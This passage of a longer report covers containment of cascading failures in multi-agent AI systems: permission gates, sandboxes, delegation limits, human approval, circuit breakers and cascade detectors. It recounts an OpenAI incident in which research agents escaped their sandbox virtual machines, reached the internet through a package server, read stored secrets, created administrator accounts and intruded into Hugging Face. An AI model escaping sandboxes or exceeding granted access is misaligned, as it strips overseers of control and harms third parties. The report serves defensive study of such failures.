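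The systems differed far more in how many tasks agents could still complete than in how much protection they gave. With Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions, Progent left 10% open, and agents completed as many tasks as they did without it. AC4A left slightly more open, 11%, and cut the share of completed tasks by 35 percentage points, so a stricter system isn't always less useful.

Short-lived credentials also limit how long an agent can use a permission. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system in which software outside the model checks every proposed action against the owner's rules and issues a credential for that action alone if it passes. In the paper's banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The software refuses the payment if the recipient appears only in text from an untrusted source.

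On AgentDojo, this reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 33% to zero, while the model's success rate on ordinary tasks fell by 7.2 percentage points. Suresh and Gao ran each test once and didn't include attackers who adapt to the defence, so zero is probably too optimistic for real use. Qishuai Jing's *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested a similar gate, in which each approval works once and only for the exact command reviewed. The gate cut attack success from 98.3% to 7.7% but wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions.

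These experiments count harmful actions, not further agents affected, so they don't give a value for R. Permissions also don't stop some kinds of spread. Suresh and Gao's system lets agents exchange messages freely and only stops the recipient from using authority it doesn't have. An outdated notice or a false claim could still pass through a whole team, because every agent that repeats it is doing something its owner allows.

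Training can make agents request less authority. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to do this and reduced its use of excess authority by 7 percentage points. This training makes an agent less inclined to overreach, and they recommend using it alongside permission gates and sandboxes, not in place of them.

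### Ten agents, with one credential or ten

Suppose a company has ten code repositories and ten agents, each looking after one. Each agent has a 2% chance of following a planted instruction in any month. The chance that at least one agent does so in a given month is about 18%, whichever credentials the agents use.

If all ten agents share a credential that can change every repository, one affected agent puts all ten repositories at risk, and an average of 1.8 repositories are exposed each month. If each agent has its own credential that works only for its own repository, the average is 0.2.

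The credentials also affect spread. With the shared credential, an affected agent can write the instruction into the nine other repositories. If each of the other agents has a 20% chance of adopting it and passing it on, R is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8. With separate credentials, the agent can write only to its own repository. If two other agents read that repository because their code depends on it, R is 0.4, and each case affects at most 1.7 agents on average, including the first. Even with this spread, the average exposure is about 0.33 repositories a month, less than a fifth of the figure for the shared credential.

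Most of the benefit comes from narrowing the credentials. Ten separate credentials that each open all ten repositories would leave both R and the exposure unchanged. They would still help the company see which agent made a change and cut off that agent without stopping the other nine. This benefit disappears if the agents can read one another's credentials, which is a risk when they run on one machine under one user account.

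This protection makes jobs that span several repositories harder. An agent that needs to rename something in three repositories must ask two colleagues or obtain a temporary credential.

Suppose the company adds a message board that all ten agents read. An affected agent can again reach nine others, and R returns to 1.8 if they are as likely as before to adopt what they read. Each newly affected agent can use its own narrow, properly issued credential to damage its own repository.

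### Limits on sub-agents

Sub-agents raise a similar problem because a parent agent can hand its authority to many of them. In Suresh and Gao's system, a sub-agent's credential covers the same action and resource as its parent's, but can't last longer or permit more uses. Each handover also reduces the number of further handovers allowed. In their tests, the system rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

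Their example policy allows three levels of delegation. With that limit instead of five levels, OpenClaw's theoretical maximum would fall from 3,905 sub-agents to 155 (5 + 25 + 125), although new ones could still start as old ones finished.

The published rule also compares each child agent's allowance with its parent's individually, without adding the children's allowances together. Unless the system also checks the total, a parent with ten permitted actions could give ten to each of five children, fifty in all. If they all had to draw on the parent's ten, creating more children would not allow more actions. There seems to be no published measurement of how much such limits reduce runaway delegation in practice.

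### Sandboxes and closed networks

Most sandboxes for agents are containers or virtual machines. A container separates programs but lets them share the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that a single flaw in that kernel can let an agent escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so an agent that takes control of that kernel still has to break through another layer to reach the host. The paper also recommends a fresh sandbox for every session, because a sandbox that several users share over time becomes a channel between them.

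Sandboxing has the clearest measured effect on spread of any measure here. OpenClaw's own sandbox completely stopped a self-spreading text in tests by Zhang and colleagues. It is less clear how well sandboxes hold against an agent that is trying to escape. According to *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), the existing benchmark of agents' ability to escape covers only containers, and there is no equivalent benchmark for stronger kinds of isolation.

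A sandbox doesn't protect what the owner puts inside it. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a virtual-machine sandbox that automatically gives the agent access to the user's current folder, because the agent has to work there. The agent can still edit or delete everything in that folder.

The overhead of isolation can be moderate. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a system that isolates an agent's add-ons from one another with less than 30% overhead on most of the queries tested. Configuration is often the larger burden. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability has to be configured.

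When network access is denied by default, an agent can reach only the addresses on an approved list. This directly reduces its contacts, but an agent whose model runs on a supplier's servers needs at least that supplier's address. Each additional address may be a channel shared with other agents. For example, an agent can use a code-hosting site both to download a program and to publish text that other agents read. None of the studies above measures the effect of network limits separately.

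### Five boundaries

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, July 2026), a research review, helps explain why a strong sandbox isn't enough. It divides an agent system by five boundaries. At the boundary between user and agent, a user's text should not gain the authority of the system's own rules. Between agent and tool, the agent should treat a tool's output as information, not as an instruction. Between agent and execution, something should be able to check or block a decision before it takes effect. Between agents, each agent should be able to question the messages it receives. Between the system and its environment, the agent should treat web pages, documents and e-mails only as observations.

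A failure can enter at one boundary and cause damage at another. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing a planted instruction and copies the instruction into the team's notes. A second agent then reads the notes and runs a command. A perfect sandbox around the first agent would not have helped, because that agent was allowed to write the note. A filter that marks web text as untrusted can also fail if a summary omits the mark. Jing and colleagues therefore recommend following the whole path of control instead of testing a single tool call or message.

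They also find that tests of the boundaries with users and with the environment are fairly mature, while isolation between agents, checks on execution, and recovery after an attack has reached shared memory have been studied less systematically. Evidence is therefore limited on the boundary between agents, which matters most for self-propagation because the threshold for spread depends on it.

### What OpenAI changed after July

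OpenAI's agents crossed several of these boundaries. On 5 and 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the parts of the package server that agents had misused, and restricted the requests agents could send to it. Agents reached the public internet again early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.

The next day, two agents separately took control of the virtual machines that held their sandboxes. One then tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent got out through the package server instead, because the agents could reach that server and it had wider access than they did.

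On 20 July OpenAI made larger changes. It required a small virtual machine for every workload in that research environment and at first allowed these machines no outbound access. It also blocked the agents' access to the package server and later removed the server from the environment.

OpenAI's longer-term design assumes that any one part may fail. High-risk workloads run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and a separate set in the surrounding cluster. OpenAI is also adding technical controls to stop a workload from changing its own network limits. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, even through another service, except for a cached service that certain jobs need.

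A second layer helps much less if it can fail together with the first. For example, if both layers trust the same package server, an agent that controls the server may get past both.

OpenAI's August report describes much of this work as still under way. The company was isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk workloads can reach, and it still allowed some other research workloads to fetch live web pages, case by case. It was also developing automated tests in which its own models look for weaknesses. OpenAI warns against treating any single control as fully robust and says that ordinary changes to a system often open new gaps. The report describes the new controls but gives no figure for how often agents get past them, so outsiders cannot judge how well the controls work.

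### Owners who want fewer limits

Even a well-tested limit does nothing if owners turn it off, and many do. Of 68 coding-agent users in Prasakis's informal survey, 26 used a sandbox and 35 never had. Among those who didn't use one, 60% had never considered it and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. A third of respondents worked in security, so sandbox use is probably lower among ordinary users.

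Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern among users of the company's coding agent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Owners have reason to bypass them, since a blocked agent may leave the job unfinished. But the results for Progent suggest that poor rules cause some of the lost usefulness and that better defaults could recover it.

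### What people approve

Requiring a person's approval is an obvious safeguard for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or sending money, but it fails if the person approves out of habit. Anthropic found that its users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated check by an AI model blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is large, though the testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic has a commercial interest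 in the automated check.

The automated check also left 30% of unneeded authority open, the most of the five systems that Sharma and colleagues measured. The two results are compatible because the check aims to block actions that are destructive or irreversible or that reach outside the user's environment, rather than every action a task doesn't need.

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants had no software background and supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Those who were asked to approve each action separately blocked 59.6% of the seven. The session was short, and the requests described each action in plain language, which may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's result. Some of the actions were also much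 less alarming, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

Yan also let some participants set standing rules, which blocked only about 40%. Participants had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions for later, and when the agent asked about an action beyond the task, they approved it two times out of three.

One remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer who sees hundreds of requests can provide more oversight on paper but less protection than one who sees five. Owners might accept a system that asks only about serious actions. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that they were fairly comfortable with limited, low-risk access but wanted stricter limits on sensitive data and destructive actions. But even early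 in a session, Anthropic's testers let through about five in six dangerous commands, so fewer requests alone won't make human approval reliable.

Clearer permission requests may also help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and requests that didn't make an action's effect clear contributed to 31. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of its agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users were evidently reading the plans, though they may have rejected many of them for reasons unrelated to safety.

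But a single request can't show everything, however it is worded. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. An e-mail reply looks harmless to the person approving it, even if it is the four-hundredth in a loop between two agents.

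## Can a runaway process be detected and stopped in time?

A simple counter can end an e-mail loop that a person approving each reply would let continue. For example, a mail program can stop replying after twenty replies in a conversation. Such measures act only after a process has begun, so their value depends on how fast they act.

Suppose a failure begins with one affected agent and the number doubles every hour. There will be 8 affected agents after three hours, 32 after five, and 1,024 after ten. Responding after five hours instead of ten halves the delay but cuts the number of affected agents by 97%.

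The tolerable delay depends on the doubling time. The Slammer worm reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, so a team that responded in half an hour would have protected almost none of them. Guan and colleagues' worm, which doubled about every 38 hours, would have grown by only about 1% in that half hour. People can deal with a process that slow if they are watching for it, but only an automatic mechanism could have stopped Slammer.

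### Limits that need no diagnosis

The simplest automatic measures don't need to detect a problem. A budget ends a job once it has used a set number of steps, tokens, dollars or hours. If a loop starts with 10 messages and has a gain of 1.1, a budget of 1,000 messages runs out in the 26th round. Doubling the budget adds only six rounds, because each round is larger than the last, so an owner can set a generous budget and still stop a growing loop fairly soon. A loop with a gain of 1 sends 10 messages every round and takes 100 rounds to use up the original budget.

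A budget can stop a runaway process only if it limits a resource that the process uses. In *Agents of Chaos*, the background programs that Ash left running made no calls to the model, so a token limit would never have ended them, but a limit on running time would have.

A rate limit restricts how much can happen each hour, but not the total. If one case doubles every hour, there are 1,024 cases after ten hours. With a limit of 20 new cases an hour, there are 132. The process is still running, but people have more time to find it. The limit has to apply to the whole group, because a thousand agents each allowed 20 messages an hour can send 20,000.

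A hop counter is a number that the first sender attaches to a message. The harness lowers it by one each time an agent passes the message on, and discards the message when it reaches zero. Internet routers use the same method to discard data that would otherwise circulate forever. With a limit of five hops, a spread with R = 1.2 affects an average of about 10 agents, including the first. With R = 3 the average is 364, because the counter limits how long a chain can get but not how widely it branches. The count is also easy to lose. If an agent rewrites a message in its own words, the count restarts at five unless the harness carries the old number over, and a note in a shared file usually has no counter at all.

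Loop detection compares an agent's latest actions with earlier ones and stops an agent that repeats itself, such as one that runs the same command three times and gets the same error. This catches simple retries. It could easily miss the relay between Ash and Flux, in which every message contained a new comment and a new question. It could also wrongly stop an agent that checks every minute whether a long calculation has finished.

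### Circuit breakers and trading halts

A circuit breaker monitors the connection between two programs and cuts it when too many requests fail. The training company AppSecEngineer describes three states, whose names come from electrical wiring:

1. While the breaker is closed, requests flow normally and the breaker counts failures.
2. When failures pass a threshold, the breaker opens and rejects every request immediately, without contacting the failing service.
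3. After a wait, the breaker becomes half-open and lets one request through. If that request succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again and the wait starts over.

Suppose 10,000 users each send a request to a service whose database is failing, and the service tries the database ten times per request. The database then receives 100,000 requests. An open circuit breaker blocks all of them while the database recovers. If all the traffic returns as soon as the breaker closes, it can overload the database again, so it is safer to restore traffic gradually.

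This kind of breaker responds to errors, and neither a successful break-in nor a false claim that passes smoothly from agent to agent produces any. To catch those, a breaker has to measure something else, such as how many new agents or machines an agent contacts in an hour.

In a trading halt, an exchange stops trading for a set time after prices fall by a set amount, so that people can check the news and buyers can return. The halt that preceded the recovery in May 2010 lasted five seconds, which is a long time for programs that trade many times a second. To be useful against a runaway loop, a halt has to last longer than one round of the loop. The agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation decide once every four minutes, so most of them would make no decision during a five-second halt.

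Halts can also add to the selling. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Regulators suspended the rule after it closed the market on two of its first four trading days. A common explanation is that investors hurried to sell before a halt could stop them.

### Tagging claims by origin

Tagging messages with their origin lets software follow a claim through a group of agents. Xie and colleagues built a defence of this kind that sits between the agents, records in a graph how claims derive from one another, and intervenes when an error starts to spread. It doesn't change the agents' roles or connections. In experiments with false claims, it prevented the claim from taking hold by the end in at least 89% of runs in every operating mode tested. Without protection, an outdated notice had reached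 every agent in five of the six frameworks.

Records of where information came from also help with repairs. Snyk's developer lesson *Cascading Failures* gives a fictional example in which a planning agent receives a faulty report that busy servers are running at 3–8% of capacity, when they are really at 30–80%. The agent plans to remove servers, and other agents carry out the plan. Alerts then become rarer because requests fail before they reach the programs that would have reported a problem, and the planning agent stores the cuts in its memory as a success. If people restore the servers but don't correct the memory, the agent will propose the same cuts again. Operators can remove the bad conclusions only if they can tell which ones came from the faulty report.

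A tag shows where a claim came from, not whether it is true. The outdated notice in Xie and colleagues' experiment was part of an agent's own standing instructions, so an accurate tag might have made the notice more convincing.

### Detecting a cascade from its pattern

Software can also look for a cascade without knowing which claim is false. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that estimates after every turn how strongly each agent influences each of the others. Agent A counts as influencing agent B if A's activity helps predict what B does next, beyond what B's own history predicts. The detector covers messages, shared memory, tool outputs and the way agents carry out their actions.

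These estimates form a matrix. CASPIAN calculates its two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence, and from them a gap:

gap = 1 − λ₂/λ₁.

In a healthy team, one pattern dominates and the gap between λ₁ and λ₂ is wide. A warning begins when λ₁ and the sum λ₁ + λ₂ both rise while the gap shrinks. Busy but harmless teamwork may raise both without steadily closing the gap.

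After a warning, CASPIAN declares a cascade immediately if a path of sufficiently strong links exists between agents and either the pattern has changed abruptly or influence is spread over several channels. Otherwise, it watches for 1/gap turns, rounded up, where the gap is λ₁ − λ₂. It then declares a cascade if the warning held for at least half of those turns and at least one turn showed an abrupt change or a spread over several channels. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.75, the gap is 0.25, so the detector watches for four turns.

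Venkatesh and colleagues tested it on 558 attacks and 169 harmless scenarios, each run in four frameworks. At a setting where 5% of harmless runs raised a false alarm, CASPIAN caught 79% of the attacks. It caught 74% within five turns of the start. These are the results for one framework, AutoGen, alongside other methods:

| Method | Attacks caught, with 5% false alarms | Caught within five turns |
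|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, a filter on single messages | 28% | 20% |
| Language model judging the last ten turns | 61% | 44% |
| BlindGuard, which looks for unusual agents in the message network | 65% | 52% |
| Language model judging the whole record afterwards | 71% | Not applicable |
| CASPIAN | 87% | 79% |

Much of the advantage comes from covering several channels. When CASPIAN used messages alone, it caught 61% of attacks across all the tests instead of 79%. The paper's figures for another framework, LLM Debate, are inconsistent. CASPIAN caught 84% of attacks in the comparison with other methods, but only 72–76% in the results for each type of attack. Even the lower figures are better than BlindGuard's 61%.

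A false-alarm rate of 5% is a serious problem if cascades are rare. Suppose one run in a thousand contains a cascade. In 10,000 runs, CASPIAN would catch about 8 of the 10 cascades and raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%. The experiment had only 676 harmless runs, which is too few to tell whether CASPIAN could reach that rate, because a single false alarm among them would be a rate of 0.15%.

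The operator's response to an alarm therefore matters as much as the alarm itself. Abandoning every flagged run would discard 5% of harmless work. Pausing each flagged run for ten minutes while something else checks it would delay runs by an average of only 30 seconds.

CASPIAN also identifies the agent where a cascade began. It was right in 73–86% of cases, depending on the framework and the set of tests, so an operator who disconnects only the suspected origin would sometimes remove the wrong agent. It correctly identified all three key agents (the origin, the one that amplified the cascade most and the main go-between) in only 33–51% of cases.

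Venkatesh and colleagues didn't test the detector against attackers who adapt to it, and they warn that it needs records from all the channels. The detector also starts from a map of the routes by which agents can influence each other, and an improvised channel like the message board at OpenAI would probably be missing from it.

### Industry guidance

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, released one for AI agents in December 2025. Cascading failures are eighth on the list (ASI08). Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and wrote that its risks "are not theoretical". They named a real incident for six of the ten risks, but none for cascading failures.

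*Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, Henderson and Nagpal's public draft of the entry, recommends automatically slowing or pausing agents when commands spread unusually fast. It also recommends a checkpoint wherever one agent hands work to another or to a tool. The checkpoint acts as a circuit breaker by testing whether the output makes sense, serves the original goal and follows the rules, so it can respond to a false claim that causes no errors. A second agent would have to approve critical decisions. Before release, developers would deliberately introduce faults and watch how they spread.

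The draft gives no thresholds for pausing an agent and no data on how well its safeguards work. All five of its scenarios are hypothetical. A second agent also adds little if it relies on the same faulty information as the first. The draft is more useful for deciding where to put circuit breakers than for judging whether a particular one will work.

Snyk proposes the more general rule of halting whenever there is doubt. It also recommends monitoring for missing signals, such as a sudden drop in alerts or a health check that has stopped reporting. In its fictional example, such monitoring would have revealed the problem hours before customers noticed.

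### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI's alarms worked several times in the summer of 2026. In late May, an internal team had already seen an agent use the first message board and reach the internet without permission. OpenAI lists three later alerts:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool reported agents scanning the research network | Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
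| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the package server failed | Staff took the server offline, replaced it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server | Staff began stopping the test five and a half hours later |

The alert on 27 June came eleven days before the agents started their July board. Responders found the right test and the right channel, so a better detector would have added little. OpenAI doesn't explain why the advice was to continue. One possible reason is that scanning a network looks less alarming in a test of hacking skills, where agents are supposed to behave like intruders.

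The discovery also failed to reach the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. When staff dealt with the compromised server in early July, those leaders didn't know about the message board or how much the contact between agents mattered. Staff repaired the server but didn't address the agents' habit of looking for one another.

OpenAI reports no further alert until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected.

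During the delay on 19 July, between the alert and the first steps to stop the test, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords, and took full control of a machine that ran the package server. A process that doubled every hour would grow more than 45-fold in that time.

Stopping everything took much longer. On 20 July responders blocked the test completely, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. That was ten days after the alert, even though OpenAI was searching for its own model in its own research environment.

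OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity, and the most serious alerts reach someone day or night. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are now expected to pause the activity. Under that rule, the June test would probably have been paused, since the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

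OpenAI says its current monitoring, which examines models' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this assessment already knowing what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate. The rate matters because people get used to alarms. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests grew, and a security team that receives false alarms every night may similarly start to dismiss them.

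### When the safeguard causes the failure

Health checks let a system stop sending work to a server that isn't responding, but Google describes how this safeguard can start a cascade. In its example, a poorly tuned program runs short of processing power under a high but expected load. Requests take longer, so more of them sit in memory, leaving less room for stored answers. With fewer stored answers, the program sends more requests to the servers behind it, which also run short of processing power and fail their health checks. If the system responds by removing them, their traffic moves to the remaining servers and can overload those too.

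Agents can make the same mistake on a larger scale. In a fictional cascade described on Schneier on Security, each cloud provider's agents locked out new customers for a sensible local reason, but together the lockouts spread the failure to other industries.

An attacker can also trip a circuit breaker on purpose. If twenty suspicious messages are enough to pause an agent, anyone who can send it twenty can pause it. A limit for each sender helps, but an attacker may have many accounts.

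Even a justified halt can do damage if it comes at the wrong moment. An agent stopped halfway through moving a customer database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. At Knight Capital, staff made the failure worse by removing software from the servers that were working. A safer stop lets the agent finish or undo its current step and blocks it from starting another. That takes longer, so it suits an agent moving records better than one sending thousands of orders a minute.

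### What a shutdown can't reach

A shutdown that leaves even a few copies running may not last. If operators delete 99% of 1,024 copies whose number doubles every hour, about ten remain. If nothing else has changed, there will be 1,024 again in less than seven hours. Closing the route by which the copies spread is therefore as urgent as deleting them.

Stopping an agent also leaves its work in place. Ash's background programs could run without it, and a later OpenAI model used material that earlier agents had left on the package server. The July agents also left material outside OpenAI. They had stored files and credentials in an account belonging to a user of another company's service, and had run commands in a third party's application on a rented cloud machine. OpenAI could switch off its own model at once, but it needed a separate process to preserve and remove the files on the outside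 service.

If a worm runs its own model on captured machines, no supplier can switch it off. The owners of those machines have to clean them one by one, so the worm survives until the slowest owners have finished.

### Measures that need more than one operator

For about a day in July, Hugging Face and OpenAI were investigating parts of the same incident without knowing it. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after an intrusion into its systems, and its investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. The companies compared their findings and connected the two cases that same day.

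This is the best argument for disclosing incidents quickly. If OpenAI had shared its June findings, other companies would have known that agents were improvising channels and looking for ways out. Operators have reasons to stay quiet, including embarrassment, legal risk and the chance that attackers will learn from the disclosure. A rule could require operators to notify affected companies promptly and privately, then publish an account once the vulnerabilities are fixed. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July and a detailed one five weeks later.

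Hop counters and origin tags would need common communication standards. They work across companies only if every harness keeps them, because a harness that strips them resets the count and hides where a message came from. Agent frameworks don't yet even share a log format, so Venkatesh and colleagues had to convert each framework's records to a common one before their detector could read them. A standard would also not help with agents that leave notes in folder names, as OpenAI's did in July.

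Companies could also test their agents together before release, with governments helping to arrange it, as Hammond and colleagues suggest. These tests should include the breakers too. Two companies might each have a breaker that works well alone, and discover only in a joint test that when one trips, the extra traffic trips the other.
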